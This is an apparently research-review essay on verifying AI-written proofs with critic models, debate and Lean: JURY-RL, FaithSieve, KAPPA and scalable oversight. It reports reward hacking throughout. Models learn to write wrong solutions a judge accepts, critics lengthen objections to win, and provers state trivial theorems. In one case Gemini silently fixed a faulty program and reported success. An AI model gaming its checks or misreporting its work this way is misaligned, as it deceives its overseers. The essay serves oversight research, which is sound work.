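In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge. The judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was right, without being able to look up the correct one. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A developer would want to stop training when accuracy peaks, but finding that peak requires correct answers, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the judge.

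Their remedy was a debate in which the model also played a critic that argued against each solution, and the judge read both sides before deciding. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training with the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

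The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments its objections grew longer until it won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. They think the players in a debate will probably end up exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way.

Other projects have trained models against a critic without obvious problems. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs, using a language model to grade each proof against a marking scheme for that problem. Reinforcement learning raised the prover's score on ProofBench from 33.3% to 44.9%, though its score on another set of olympiad problems barely changed. These scores came from Gemini 3 Pro, a different and stronger model than the training grader, so the prover probably didn't just learn to exploit the training grader. An experienced evaluator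 read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking and only one large disagreement with Gemini's grades. The marking schemes may have helped because they specified which steps a proof needed, whereas a critic of new research has no such list.

### Checking and retraining the critic

Shao and colleagues trained a second critic to check the first one's objections, using experts' ratings of such objections. When training the first critic, they multiplied its reward for giving the right score by the second critic's rating of its analysis. An analysis that gave the right score for an invented reason could therefore receive no reward.

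Shao and colleagues also made the prover assess its own proof. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the second critic fully approves the written self-assessment, the rewards are:

| Critic's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that can't solve a problem therefore gets a higher reward if it reports the failure. But the critic's score sets the reward, so a wrong proof that the critic accepts as correct still earns the full amount.

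For this reason, the researchers kept retraining the critic on the prover's newest proofs. The critic read each proof many times, and the second critic assessed every reported flaw several times. If, in enough readings, the critic found a flaw that most of these assessments confirmed, the proof received a low label. If the critic found no real flaw in any reading, the proof was labelled correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

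Repeated readings can catch mistakes that a single reading misses, so training on the new labels can improve the critic. But if every reading misses a mistake, the process labels the proof correct and trains the critic to accept similar proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no error rate.

Using a large search, the finished prover scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. Human experts graded these proofs, so the prover can't have earned its scores by exploiting the critic. Training against a critic can evidently produce a much better prover, at least on competition problems.

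Later projects also check the critic's reasoning, but less strictly. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), the critic could earn a reward for garbled reasoning if its verdict happened to be right, so the developers added a judge that rejects garbled text but doesn't check the mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, another model compared each of the critic's analyses with the reference, but a right verdict still earned half the reward if the explanation matched poorly. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) used a second check on the critic's judgments only to prepare training examples, not when the finished system checks a proof.

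### Training against Lean

Lean accepts a proof, whatever its style, only if every inference follows the rules. A prover might still exploit a bug in the kernel, like those found in 2026, or in the software around it. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) had to discard between 4 and 19 proofs in each of four experiments because they had passed the usual checks despite relying on the axiom that stands in for missing proofs. Stricter checks can catch such cases.

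The statement is easier to exploit. Suppose a model has to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and it writes the formal statement itself:

```lean
theorem wanted : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by sorry
theorem easier : ∃ p : ℕ, 100 < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := ⟨101, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

The second theorem states only that some prime is greater than 100. If every accepted theorem earned the same reward, the model would learn to write trivial theorems like this one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the same danger in software, where a model can write a specification so weak that proving it is meaningless.

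Someone other than the prover therefore has to write the statement, and the prover must be unable to change it. Another model can do this, but not if it is rewarded when the prover succeeds, because it would learn to write easy statements. Cornish and colleagues suspected that a similar pressure had led specialized translators to correct errors silently.

Jana and colleagues let one agent write both the statement and the proof. They instruct it to write the statement before looking for useful results in Mathlib, and warn it that if an automatic tactic proves the whole theorem, something is probably missing from the statement. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the agent following them, so a separate comparison with the original theorem is still necessary. If a language model makes that comparison, the agent is again being trained against a critic, though one with much less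 to read.

### JURY-RL: votes and proofs

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used Lean to train models on problems with a final answer, without giving them the correct answers. The procedure for each problem is:

1. The model in training writes eight solutions, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A second model writes up to eight Lean statements claiming that the candidate is the answer. A third model compares them with the problem and selects one.
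3. A fourth model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the selected statement.
4. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with the candidate answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

The model being trained affects only the candidate answer, so it can't weaken the statement directly. But the method doesn't check the written solutions, so a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning earns the same reward as a sound one.

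If there is no proof, the candidate may be wrong, or the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. Giving every solution the same reward would teach the model nothing, because this kind of training depends on differences within the group. Chen and colleagues instead give the most common answer a very small penalty and compare the remaining solutions with one another. Suppose four solutions give the answer 12, three give 15 and one gives 20:

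| Answer | Number of solutions | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.0025 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.086 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.248 |

Among the four minority solutions, each 15 matches two of the other three and the 20 matches none, so the average agreement is 1/2. The method subtracts this average from each solution's agreement and multiplies the result by the share of solutions that gave the most common answer, here also 1/2. A final adjustment of 0.0025 makes the eight rewards add up to zero.

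Nothing in this calculation shows that 15 is right. The rule's purpose is to keep the model exploring instead of settling on an answer that Lean couldn't confirm. Chen and colleagues compared it with three alternatives, using average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general tasks:

| If Lean accepts no proof | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the most common answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
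| Reward a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Give no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Use JURY-RL's rule | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

Rewarding the most common answer left the two Qwen models solving none of the 2024 AIME problems. Giving no reward avoided most of the damage, and JURY-RL's rule added between 0.7 and 1.9 points.

These differences may be partly chance. Rewarding the most common answer whether or not Lean proves it is ordinary majority voting, which Chen and colleagues also tested separately. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4 in that separate test but 34.2 in this one. Either results vary a lot between runs or the two implementations differed, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence.

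The comparison with a model judge has the same limitation. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is now an old model. The average scores on the five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 37.3 | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| JURY-RL | 39.1 | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| Correct answers | 38.7 | 32.0 | 48.4 |

JURY-RL beat the judge by 1.5 to 3.1 points with all three models. Its lead was larger, at 2.6 to 10.1 points, when a model had several attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed.

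The Lean pipeline was also more selective than the judge. For every 100 correct answers in the training set, the pipeline accepted 88, along with about 16 wrong ones, while the judge accepted 96, along with about 31 wrong ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's false acceptances mainly to translation, not to Lean. Missed proofs seemed to matter less. When the pipeline attempted each proof once, it confirmed only about 30% of correct answers, but training eventually reached a similar accuracy.

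Training doesn't seem to have made the pipeline less reliable. The share of problems on which Lean proved the most common answer rose from 53.0% to 70.7%, and the share on which the proved answer was right rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. If the model had learned to exploit mistranslations, the first share should have risen by a larger proportion than the second. However, both before and after training, the ratio between the two shares is almost exactly what the published accuracy figures imply, so the researchers may have calculated one share from the other instead of measuring both.

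The Lean checks added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, while the judge added about 80. The system stores its verdicts, so the added time falls as the same answers recur.

On harder problems, Lean may prove so little that training stalls. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) addresses this by giving partial credit for each condition that a program provably meets. Partial credit raised the success rate at writing verified code to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% when only a complete proof earned a reward. It made little difference on an easier repair task.

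### Overseeing a system stronger than its overseers

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people can't check unaided. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that formal proof makes this possible because people need to check only that the short formal statement means what they intended, and the kernel checks the long proof. For example, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 came without a paper, so experts checked the statement and relied on several kernels to check the proof.

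The rules of a proof assistant don't become easier to satisfy when the prover improves. If the kernel is sound, even a superhuman system can't make it accept a false theorem. No critic can offer this guarantee, because a stronger prover may find mistakes that a weaker critic overlooks, as happened in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

Dougherty and von Hippel (2026) object in *Formal Methods are not Slopless* that this confidence is often misplaced. They focus mainly on software, and one of their points is that a proof may be about the wrong thing. When they gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test, it corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported success.

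Another objection is that a formal model may differ from the real system. A proof about a program might ignore the compiler, the chip or the nuclear reactor that the program controls. Including them makes the specification much longer, and reviewing it may then be as hard as reviewing the program. The paper also warns that proof assistants were not designed to resist an adversary, and that an AI system with an incentive to cheat will look for weaknesses in them.

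The kernel bugs of 2026 confirmed that last warning, but developers have since fixed them and added stronger kernels and an isolated checking process, so this part of the objection is now much weaker for anyone who uses those tools. As a partial answer to the problem of wrong statements, one reader of the essay said he writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are his own accidents and not ones a system has chosen.

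The gap between a formal model and reality is harder to close. It doesn't arise for a theorem about prime numbers, because the theorem doesn't describe a physical system. For software, a reader suggested writing the program in Lean itself, which removes one translation, but the behavior of the compiler and the hardware could still differ from the formal model. Dougherty and von Hippel still work on using formal methods for AI security, and see better ways of writing and checking specifications as a large part of the solution.

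Miranda's argument therefore works best for theorems in pure mathematics that have short statements and well-reviewed definitions. A stronger system that writes its own definitions may have a reason to make them misleading.

Miranda is more optimistic about how much else can be formalized, and suggests that even love could be expressed mathematically. But expressing a claim formally is not enough to verify it. Even with a formal definition of a safe medicine, people would still have to decide whether the definition captures what they mean by "safe" and find out whether a particular medicine satisfies it.

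Overseers will also have to judge work for which nobody has a formal statement, such as summaries of long documents, open-ended research and decisions that trade one value against another. Kenton and colleagues name these as the tasks where methods like debate are most needed. Expert audits can supply information that a critic lacks, but they too become less reliable as the system surpasses the experts. Debate is meant to help with this by having an equally strong system point out the flaws. So far, the evidence that debate keeps a weaker judge reliable comes from mathematics problems with known answers, which let researchers measure whether it worked.

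## Can a system formalize only the steps in dispute?

A hybrid checker has a critic read the whole proof and uses Lean only where the critic has doubts. The two are combined because a critic's mistakes add up. If a critic has an independent 1% chance of missing each wrong step, it has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of missing at least one in a long manuscript with 40 wrong steps. False objections to correct steps add up in the same way.

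Lean could settle many disputed steps, but each step it checks must be translated and formally proved. If the critic doubts only four steps of a 40-step proof, formalizing just those four saves roughly nine-tenths of the work. This helps only if the errors are among those four. In JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues used a vote to choose which final answer to send to Lean, but a system that checks a written proof has to choose which steps to send.

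### FaithSieve, stage by stage

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the first wrong step in a written proof. In one example, a solution about the quadratic function *ax*² + *bx* + *c* contains the correctly derived equations 12*a* − 2*b* = 20 and 9*a* + *b* = 14, followed by the incorrect conclusion that *a* = 4/3.

A language model first splits the solution into single inferences. It is instructed not to correct mistakes or drop words such as "only" and "unique", because a small repair could remove the error the system is looking for. The model records the known facts and the current goal before and after each inference. In the example, the inference adds the fact *a* = 4/3 and leaves the goal unchanged.

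The model then gives each inference a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system selects the first inference that scores above 0.6, and up to six before it, as candidates for formal checking, because an error may become noticeable only when a later step uses it. The olympiad proofs in the study averaged about 16 inferences, and the system selected 31.5% of these inferences.

Each selected inference becomes an explicit claim. Here the claim is that the known equations imply *a* = 4/3. An inference that adds a fact and changes the goal becomes two claims, so the system can't rely on the new fact before checking it. If the proof splits into cases, one claim is that the cases cover every possibility.

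Next, a model translates the claim into Lean. In simplified form, the translation is:

```lean
theorem a_value (a b : ℝ) (h1 : 12 * a - 2 * b = 20) (h2 : 9 * a + b = 14) :
    a = 4 / 3 := by sorry
```

Once the translation compiles, a model rates how faithful it is, and the system combines the ratings into one score:

faithfulness = √(*P* × *C*) × *H*

The model rates how well the translation preserves each assumption and each part of the conclusion, from 0 (missing or changed) to 1 (preserved). *P* is the average rating for the assumptions, and *C* is the average for the parts of the conclusion. *H* is the average of five broader ratings, which cover whether the translation is about the same inference, is about the same objects, keeps the direction of the implication, keeps assumptions and conclusions in their roles, and avoids being trivially true.

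If the two equations were the only assumptions and the translation left out 9*a* + *b* = 14, *P* would be 1/2. With *C* = 1 and *H* = 0.9, the score would be about 0.64. Because the formula multiplies *P* by *C*, a translation that kept every assumption but had an unrelated conclusion would score 0, whereas a simple average of *P* and *C* would give it 1/2. A translation that proves the converse of the claim is wrong even if it has a high average. The system returns a low-scoring translation for revision, with a list of what changed.

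Claims about particular numbers, such as 1² + 2² = 7, go to SymPy, a program for symbolic calculation. The rest go to Lean. If the system thinks a claim is probably right, it tries to prove the claim, and otherwise it tries to prove the negation. In the example, it proved the negation:

```lean
theorem a_value_wrong (a b : ℝ) (h1 : 12 * a - 2 * b = 20) (h2 : 9 * a + b = 14) :
    a ≠ 4 / 3 := by
  intro h
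  linarith
```

Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30*a* = 48, so the right value is 8/5. (Wang and colleagues' own commentary gives it as 4/5, which is also wrong. Lean had checked only that *a* isn't 4/3.)

If Lean accepts no proof within ten minutes, the result is "inconclusive". A missing proof doesn't count as evidence of an error, as in CovCal, the abstaining system by Bourigault and colleagues. The system then combines the formal results with the critic's comments and reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a language model weighs everything and decides.

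### How much of the gain comes from Lean?

Wang and colleagues tested the system on proofs that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had written for 350 olympiad problems and 200 university problems. Doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first incorrect step, if any, in each proof. A prediction counts as exact if it matches that step, or if it is correctly "no error".

| Exact predictions | Olympiad | University |
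|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72.29% | 75.0% |
| FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | 81.43% | 84.5% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Of the 153 correct olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 alone rejected 33 and FaithSieve rejected 14. Each accepted 8 of the 197 wrong proofs. FaithSieve identified the step containing the error in 146 of the wrong proofs, compared with 133 for GPT-5.4 alone. On the university problems, FaithSieve reduced false alarms from 22 to 9 but accepted 6 wrong proofs instead of 4.

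One would expect this from the design, because Lean can verify a correct step that the critic flagged, but a wrong step usually reaches Lean only if the critic flags it or something soon after it.

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and measured exact accuracy on the olympiad problems to find out which parts mattered. Qwen3.5-9B is a much smaller model.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
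|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Splitting only | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| Splitting and a critique of each inference, no Lean or SymPy | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Lean and SymPy, but on the original long steps | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Everything, with a weak or no faithfulness threshold | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |

With GPT-5.4, splitting the proof and criticizing each inference added about 1 percentage point, and formal checks added another 8. With Qwen, the same two changes added 17 and 3 points. A strong model apparently already handles long steps well, so it gains more from formal evidence, while a small model gains mostly from having less to read at once. But Lean's contribution depends on the splitting, since without splitting, the formal checks made GPT-5.4 over 11 points worse than using no Lean. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because one percentage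 point is only 3.5 proofs.

The faithfulness threshold also seems to matter a great deal, although it lets many unfaithful translations through. Two experts reviewed 135 translations and judged 20 unfaithful. The system had accepted 13 of those 20, and six of those 13 were trivial or vacuous. It is surprising that such a weak filter could add 10 points, but perhaps the few translations it stops are unusually misleading.

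Formalizing only selected steps makes formal checking practical, but the full system still used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, 137 times as many as the model alone, which used 900.

### The locality problem

Lean can make a checker worse because a strong prover can prove a conclusion without following the written argument. Suppose a solution says that if *x* > 2, then *x*² > 5, so *x*² > 3. The first inference is wrong, since 2.1² = 4.41, but the conclusion is true, and a prover can prove it directly from *x* > 2.

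```lean
theorem whole_chain (x : ℝ) (h : x > 2) : x ^ 2 > 3 := by nlinarith
theorem first_link  (x : ℝ) (h : x > 2) : x ^ 2 > 5 := by sorry
theorem second_link (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 > 5) : x ^ 2 > 3 := by linarith
```

If the system checks the passage as one step, it accepts a valid proof of `whole_chain` and misses the error. If it checks each link separately, no proof can replace the `sorry` in `first_link`, because the claim is false at *x* = 2.1. Wang and colleagues call this problem a locality mismatch. GPT-6 Astra bypassed the false factorization of the cubic polynomial in the same way. Splitting a proof into smaller claims reduces the problem, but any claim that still contains two inferences can hide an error in the first.

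Models that write Lean proofs often take such shortcuts. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to write out its reasoning and then give a complete Lean proof. Very few of the proofs compiled, and most that did were a single automatic command that bore little resemblance to the reasoning. Some developers encourage shortcuts. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* includes a prompt with the advice to ignore the original proof when it is easier for Lean to try every case. This is a good way to prove a theorem, but the resulting proof would not show whether the original argument is correct.

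A developer can also forbid shortcuts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues told their models never to describe in words a stronger or more detailed argument than the matching Lean line proves. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) goes further with a system that checks statistics papers. Its prover must follow the paper's own proof and stop at any step it can't justify. In a demonstration, a note claimed that *x*² ≥ *x* for every real *x* because *x* and *x* − 1 always have the same sign. The prover stopped at the remark about signs, and another agent then refuted the claim in Lean with *x* = 1/2.

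She and Wang tested KAPPA on the uncorrected versions of three published papers. In all three, it found the error at the step identified in the authors' correction. One paper, on a method for drawing random samples, called a corollary a direct consequence of a theorem. But the theorem requires a bound on how fast a gradient grows, and KAPPA proved in Lean that the bound fails when a parameter *β* is between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58). The correction, which KAPPA had no access to, came seven years after the paper and gives the same range.

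KAPPA attempts every numbered result in a paper instead of selecting doubtful steps. A run can take hours, but the system can find errors that don't look suspicious.

### Checking afterwards or along the way

An earlier system, *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also checks every step, but it uses the results to choose among finished solutions. A model wrote five solutions to each problem, and GPT-4o translated each step into a small Lean theorem, with the situation before the step as the assumption and the result of the step as the conclusion. A prover then tried up to 16 times to prove each theorem.

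Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, its translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the prover found no proof. A very small neural network uses the sequence of states to predict whether the solution is right. The system combines this prediction with the score of a process reward model, which evaluates the solution's text, and picks the solution with the best total.

On 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 answered 49.1% correctly when it generated one solution per problem. Using the reward model alone to choose among five solutions raised this to 58.1%, and the complete system reached 60.0%. No selection method could have exceeded 70.8%, because the other problems had no correct solution among the five. With three other models, the formal checks added between 0.6 and 2.7 points to the reward model's result.

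The gain may be small partly because the network receives so little information. Its input shows that the prover failed on step 4, for example, but not the content of step 4 or why the prover failed. Safe also has no state for a step that Lean has refuted. Its final score is a statistical prediction, so a high score doesn't mean that the proof is valid, and one failed step doesn't rule out a solution. LeanSide, which Guo and colleagues built for students, reports on individual steps instead.

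*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets a model call Lean while it is still writing. The model picks out the critical steps and sends only those to be checked. Another model translates each step into Lean, and the system translates the result back into ordinary language to compare it with the original. A prover then tries to prove both the claim and its negation. The system stores the steps that Lean confirms so that later formal statements can use them as assumptions. If Lean refutes a step, the model can change course before building on the mistake.

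DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 50% of the 2025 AIME problems without HERMES and 70% with it. Ospanov and colleagues also reran Safe with a newer translator and prover, and it reached 60%, the same as a majority vote among five solutions. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so HERMES solved three more than the updated Safe. On the 500 competition problems, its lead over the updated Safe was 1.8 percentage points, or nine problems.

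These scores are for final answers and don't amount to verified proofs. In a human audit from the same study, 80% of the translated steps from the AIME problems were faithful. The model called Lean about ten times per problem. If each translation had an independent 80% chance of being faithful, all ten would be faithful only 11% of the time.

*Magenta* formalizes the problem and its answer as a whole, rather than only the steps in dispute. If the formal proof fails, a model decides whether to derive the solution again or repair only the part that failed.

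### Sending only the objections to Lean

A system can reduce the work further by formalizing the critic's objection instead of the disputed step. If a critic says that a claim fails for a particular number, Lean can check that number, which is often much easier than proving the claim. In KAPPA, an objection enters the report only after a second agent has confirmed it, preferably with a counterexample that Lean accepts. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a similar rule for a large geometry project. One agent assumes that each new formal statement is false or trivial and looks for a counterexample, though the statement may still be false if the agent finds none. Where possible, the agent writes the counterexample in Lean, and the coordinating agent runs the code before anyone changes the statement.

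Some objections can't be checked in Lean. Zhang and colleagues examined nine cases in which GPT-5.2 had rejected a translation for a reason that reviewers considered wrong. Lean refuted four of these reasons. Three others were about whether a definition matched the one in a textbook, which Lean can't check, and refuting the last two required a theorem about integration that Mathlib doesn't have. Refuting an objection also doesn't show that the translation is right, because the translation may have another fault that the critic didn't mention.

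*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a theoretical argument for checking only the disputed step. One AI system writes out every step of a computation, an opponent points to a step it considers wrong, and a verifier checks just that step. The verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the computation contains an error, an honest opponent can find it by running the computation itself, but if the opponent overlooks the error, the verifier checks the wrong step. The argument also assumes that each step follows an exact rule, which is true of an inference in a written proof only after someone has formalized it.

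### When do local checks add up to a proof?

Even if every step passes its own check, the steps may not fit together. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions for them to fit in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. Their system rewrites a proof as modules in ordinary language rather than Lean. Each module has premises, a conclusion and an argument connecting them. A critic checks each module separately, assuming the conclusions of any other modules that the module cites.

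For these checks to establish the theorem, the steps must not cite one another in a circle. "*n* is even because *n* + 1 is odd" and "*n* + 1 is odd because *n* is even" are both valid inferences, but together they do not establish whether *n* is even. A module that uses a lemma must also show that the lemma's premises hold. An assumption made for one case must stay within that case, and the final conclusion must be the intended theorem.

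Stating the premises also makes some errors easier to see. In a solution to an olympiad problem, one result was that a set *S* can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma cited this result as though it meant that all nonzero elements of *S* had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The critic caught the error when it had the earlier result next to the argument that cited it.

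Barkallah and colleagues tested this method on 16 AI-written research proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a critic that read the original text. About three-quarters of the errors reported by either method were real. On 100 research papers with known errors, a smaller model still missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs. Splitting a proof evidently helps even without formal checking, but it still misses many errors.

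Lean can check that the steps fit together even when it hasn't checked the steps. Here is the earlier theorem about odd squares, with both intermediate claims left unproved:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h
  have h1 : n ^ 2 = 4 * (m * (m + 1)) + 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : Even (m * (m + 1)) := by sorry
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h2
  rw [h1, hk]
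  omega
```

Lean accepts this with a warning, so the two claims are enough to prove the theorem. If a critic doubts `h1`, a prover can work on that claim alone, and the reader can see that `h2` still rests on the critic's judgment. Somebody has to translate every intermediate claim but doesn't have to prove each one formally. KAPPA similarly lists results from other papers as named assumptions of the theorem, and its verdict is then "verified conditionally".

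After a step fails, a system needs a rule for what can be assumed in later steps. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), which concerns proofs about computer programs, keeps the failed conclusion as an assumption. Later steps then don't fail just because of the earlier mistake, which makes the original error easier to find. But if the failed conclusion is false, it may contradict the other assumptions. A prover can prove anything from contradictory assumptions, so a pass is then weak evidence that a later step is correct.

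### What escapes

The most obvious danger is that the critic never flags a wrong step. A human reviewer examined FaithSieve's choices in 50 proofs and found that it had flagged only 174 of 267 faulty inferences. It did better on first errors, which matter most, flagging them in 23 of the 25 wrong proofs. The model can also lose errors earlier, when it splits the proof. In another sample of 50, the split version preserved the first error in 43. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the first error is both preserved and flagged about 79% of the time. FaithSieve named the right step in 74% of the wrong olympiad proofs, so these early stages may explain many of its failures, though both audits were small.

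A proof can fail because it omits something, even if every written step is valid. Suppose someone claims that *n* > *n* + 1 for every natural number *n*, and offers only an inductive step: if *n* > *n* + 1, then adding 1 to both sides gives *n* + 1 > *n* + 2. That inference is valid, but the proof has no base case. A system that checks only the written steps can miss this, and it can also miss an omitted case in a proof by cases. FaithSieve checks whether the cases are complete, but only if it selects the passage where the proof divides into cases. A Lean outline like the one for `odd_square` would expose either omission, because Lean would report the missing part.

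A proof can also consist entirely of valid steps but prove an easier result than the required theorem. For research problems, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that compares the proof's main theorem with the assigned problem.

### Correlated errors

Suppose two critics each miss 10% of wrong steps. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 1%, but if they miss the same steps, the second critic adds nothing. In FaithSieve, one model splits the proof, chooses the suspicious inferences and translates them, so a single misconception can affect every stage. GPT-5.4 accepted eight wrong olympiad proofs alone and eight inside FaithSieve. The two sets may differ, but the equal counts suggest that the extra stages did little to catch errors that the model tends to miss.

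Wang and colleagues also tested whether more readings could replace the formal checks, using Qwen3.5-9B on 200 reasoning problems that involved arithmetic, tracking objects and matching brackets. The most common answer from 241 readings was right 51.0% of the time, slightly less often than a single reading. FaithSieve took about as much computation and was right 61.0% of the time. On 90 problems, the model gave the same answer in all 241 readings. The published figures also imply that it never gave the right answer on 54 problems, so no way of counting the votes could have helped there. A system without Lean, which split the reasoning and had models attack and defend each suspected error, was right 55.5% of the time with 83% of the tokens.

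Formal evidence helps because the model's misconceptions about a calculation don't affect how Lean checks it. However, Lean checks only what the model submits. KAPPA's writers and reviewers work in separate conversations, but they all run on two Claude models, so their mistakes may overlap.

A system could also send Lean a random sample of steps, including ones the critic did not flag. This would rarely catch a particular error, but it would give an estimate of how many errors the critic misses. If 1% of the unflagged steps were wrong, a random sample of 300 of them would contain at least one wrong step about 95% of the time. Lean would also fail to prove some correct steps, so a person would have to read the failures.
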